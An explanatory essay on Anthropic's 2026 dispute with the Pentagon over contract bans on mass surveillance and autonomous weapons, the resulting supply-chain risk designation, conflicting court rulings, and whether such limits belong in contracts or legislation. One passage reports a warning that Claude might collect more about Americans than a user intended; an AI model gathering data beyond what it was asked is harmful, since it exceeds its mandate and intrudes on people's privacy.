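In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to impose a limit on AI surveillance that Congress had not imposed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and the government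 ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts reviewed the measures under different laws:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, with a narrower definition of risk | 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
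| Why the government acted | To punish the company's public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to the deployed system | It shapes each new version through training |

The appeals majority held that the statute covers a supplier that restricts its product for good reasons, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in November that the court probably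 would.

The first argument for such limits is that the law has gaps. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law does not address. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, made the same argument to the appeals court, pointing to the huge datasets the government already holds. A supplier also knows how its model fails, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

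According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the government replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it had no interest in it. If so, the clause would have barely constrained it. The two sides disagreed over who decides what counts as lawful, or as mass surveillance when an agency analyses data it already has. The government's supporters have a point on that question. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's usage policy, and another company might restrict uses that the public wants.

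The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court because it believes the state should not punish a company for refusing its demands. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF also objects to leaving people's privacy to closed-door contract talks and says it wants Congress to legislate.

More fundamentally, the limits protected Americans but not South Americans, and the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence. Ordinary customers came under a stricter policy. The Pentagon's terms were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth also told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and an agency in Buenos Aires or Brasília could find such a supplier just as easily.

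A legislature could write the limits itself and require them in every surveillance contract, which would remove the objection that a company is making public policy. The contracts could also require suppliers to let inspectors test the software. Buenos Aires might have avoided its long dispute over auditing its facial recognition system if it had settled those terms before signing the contract.
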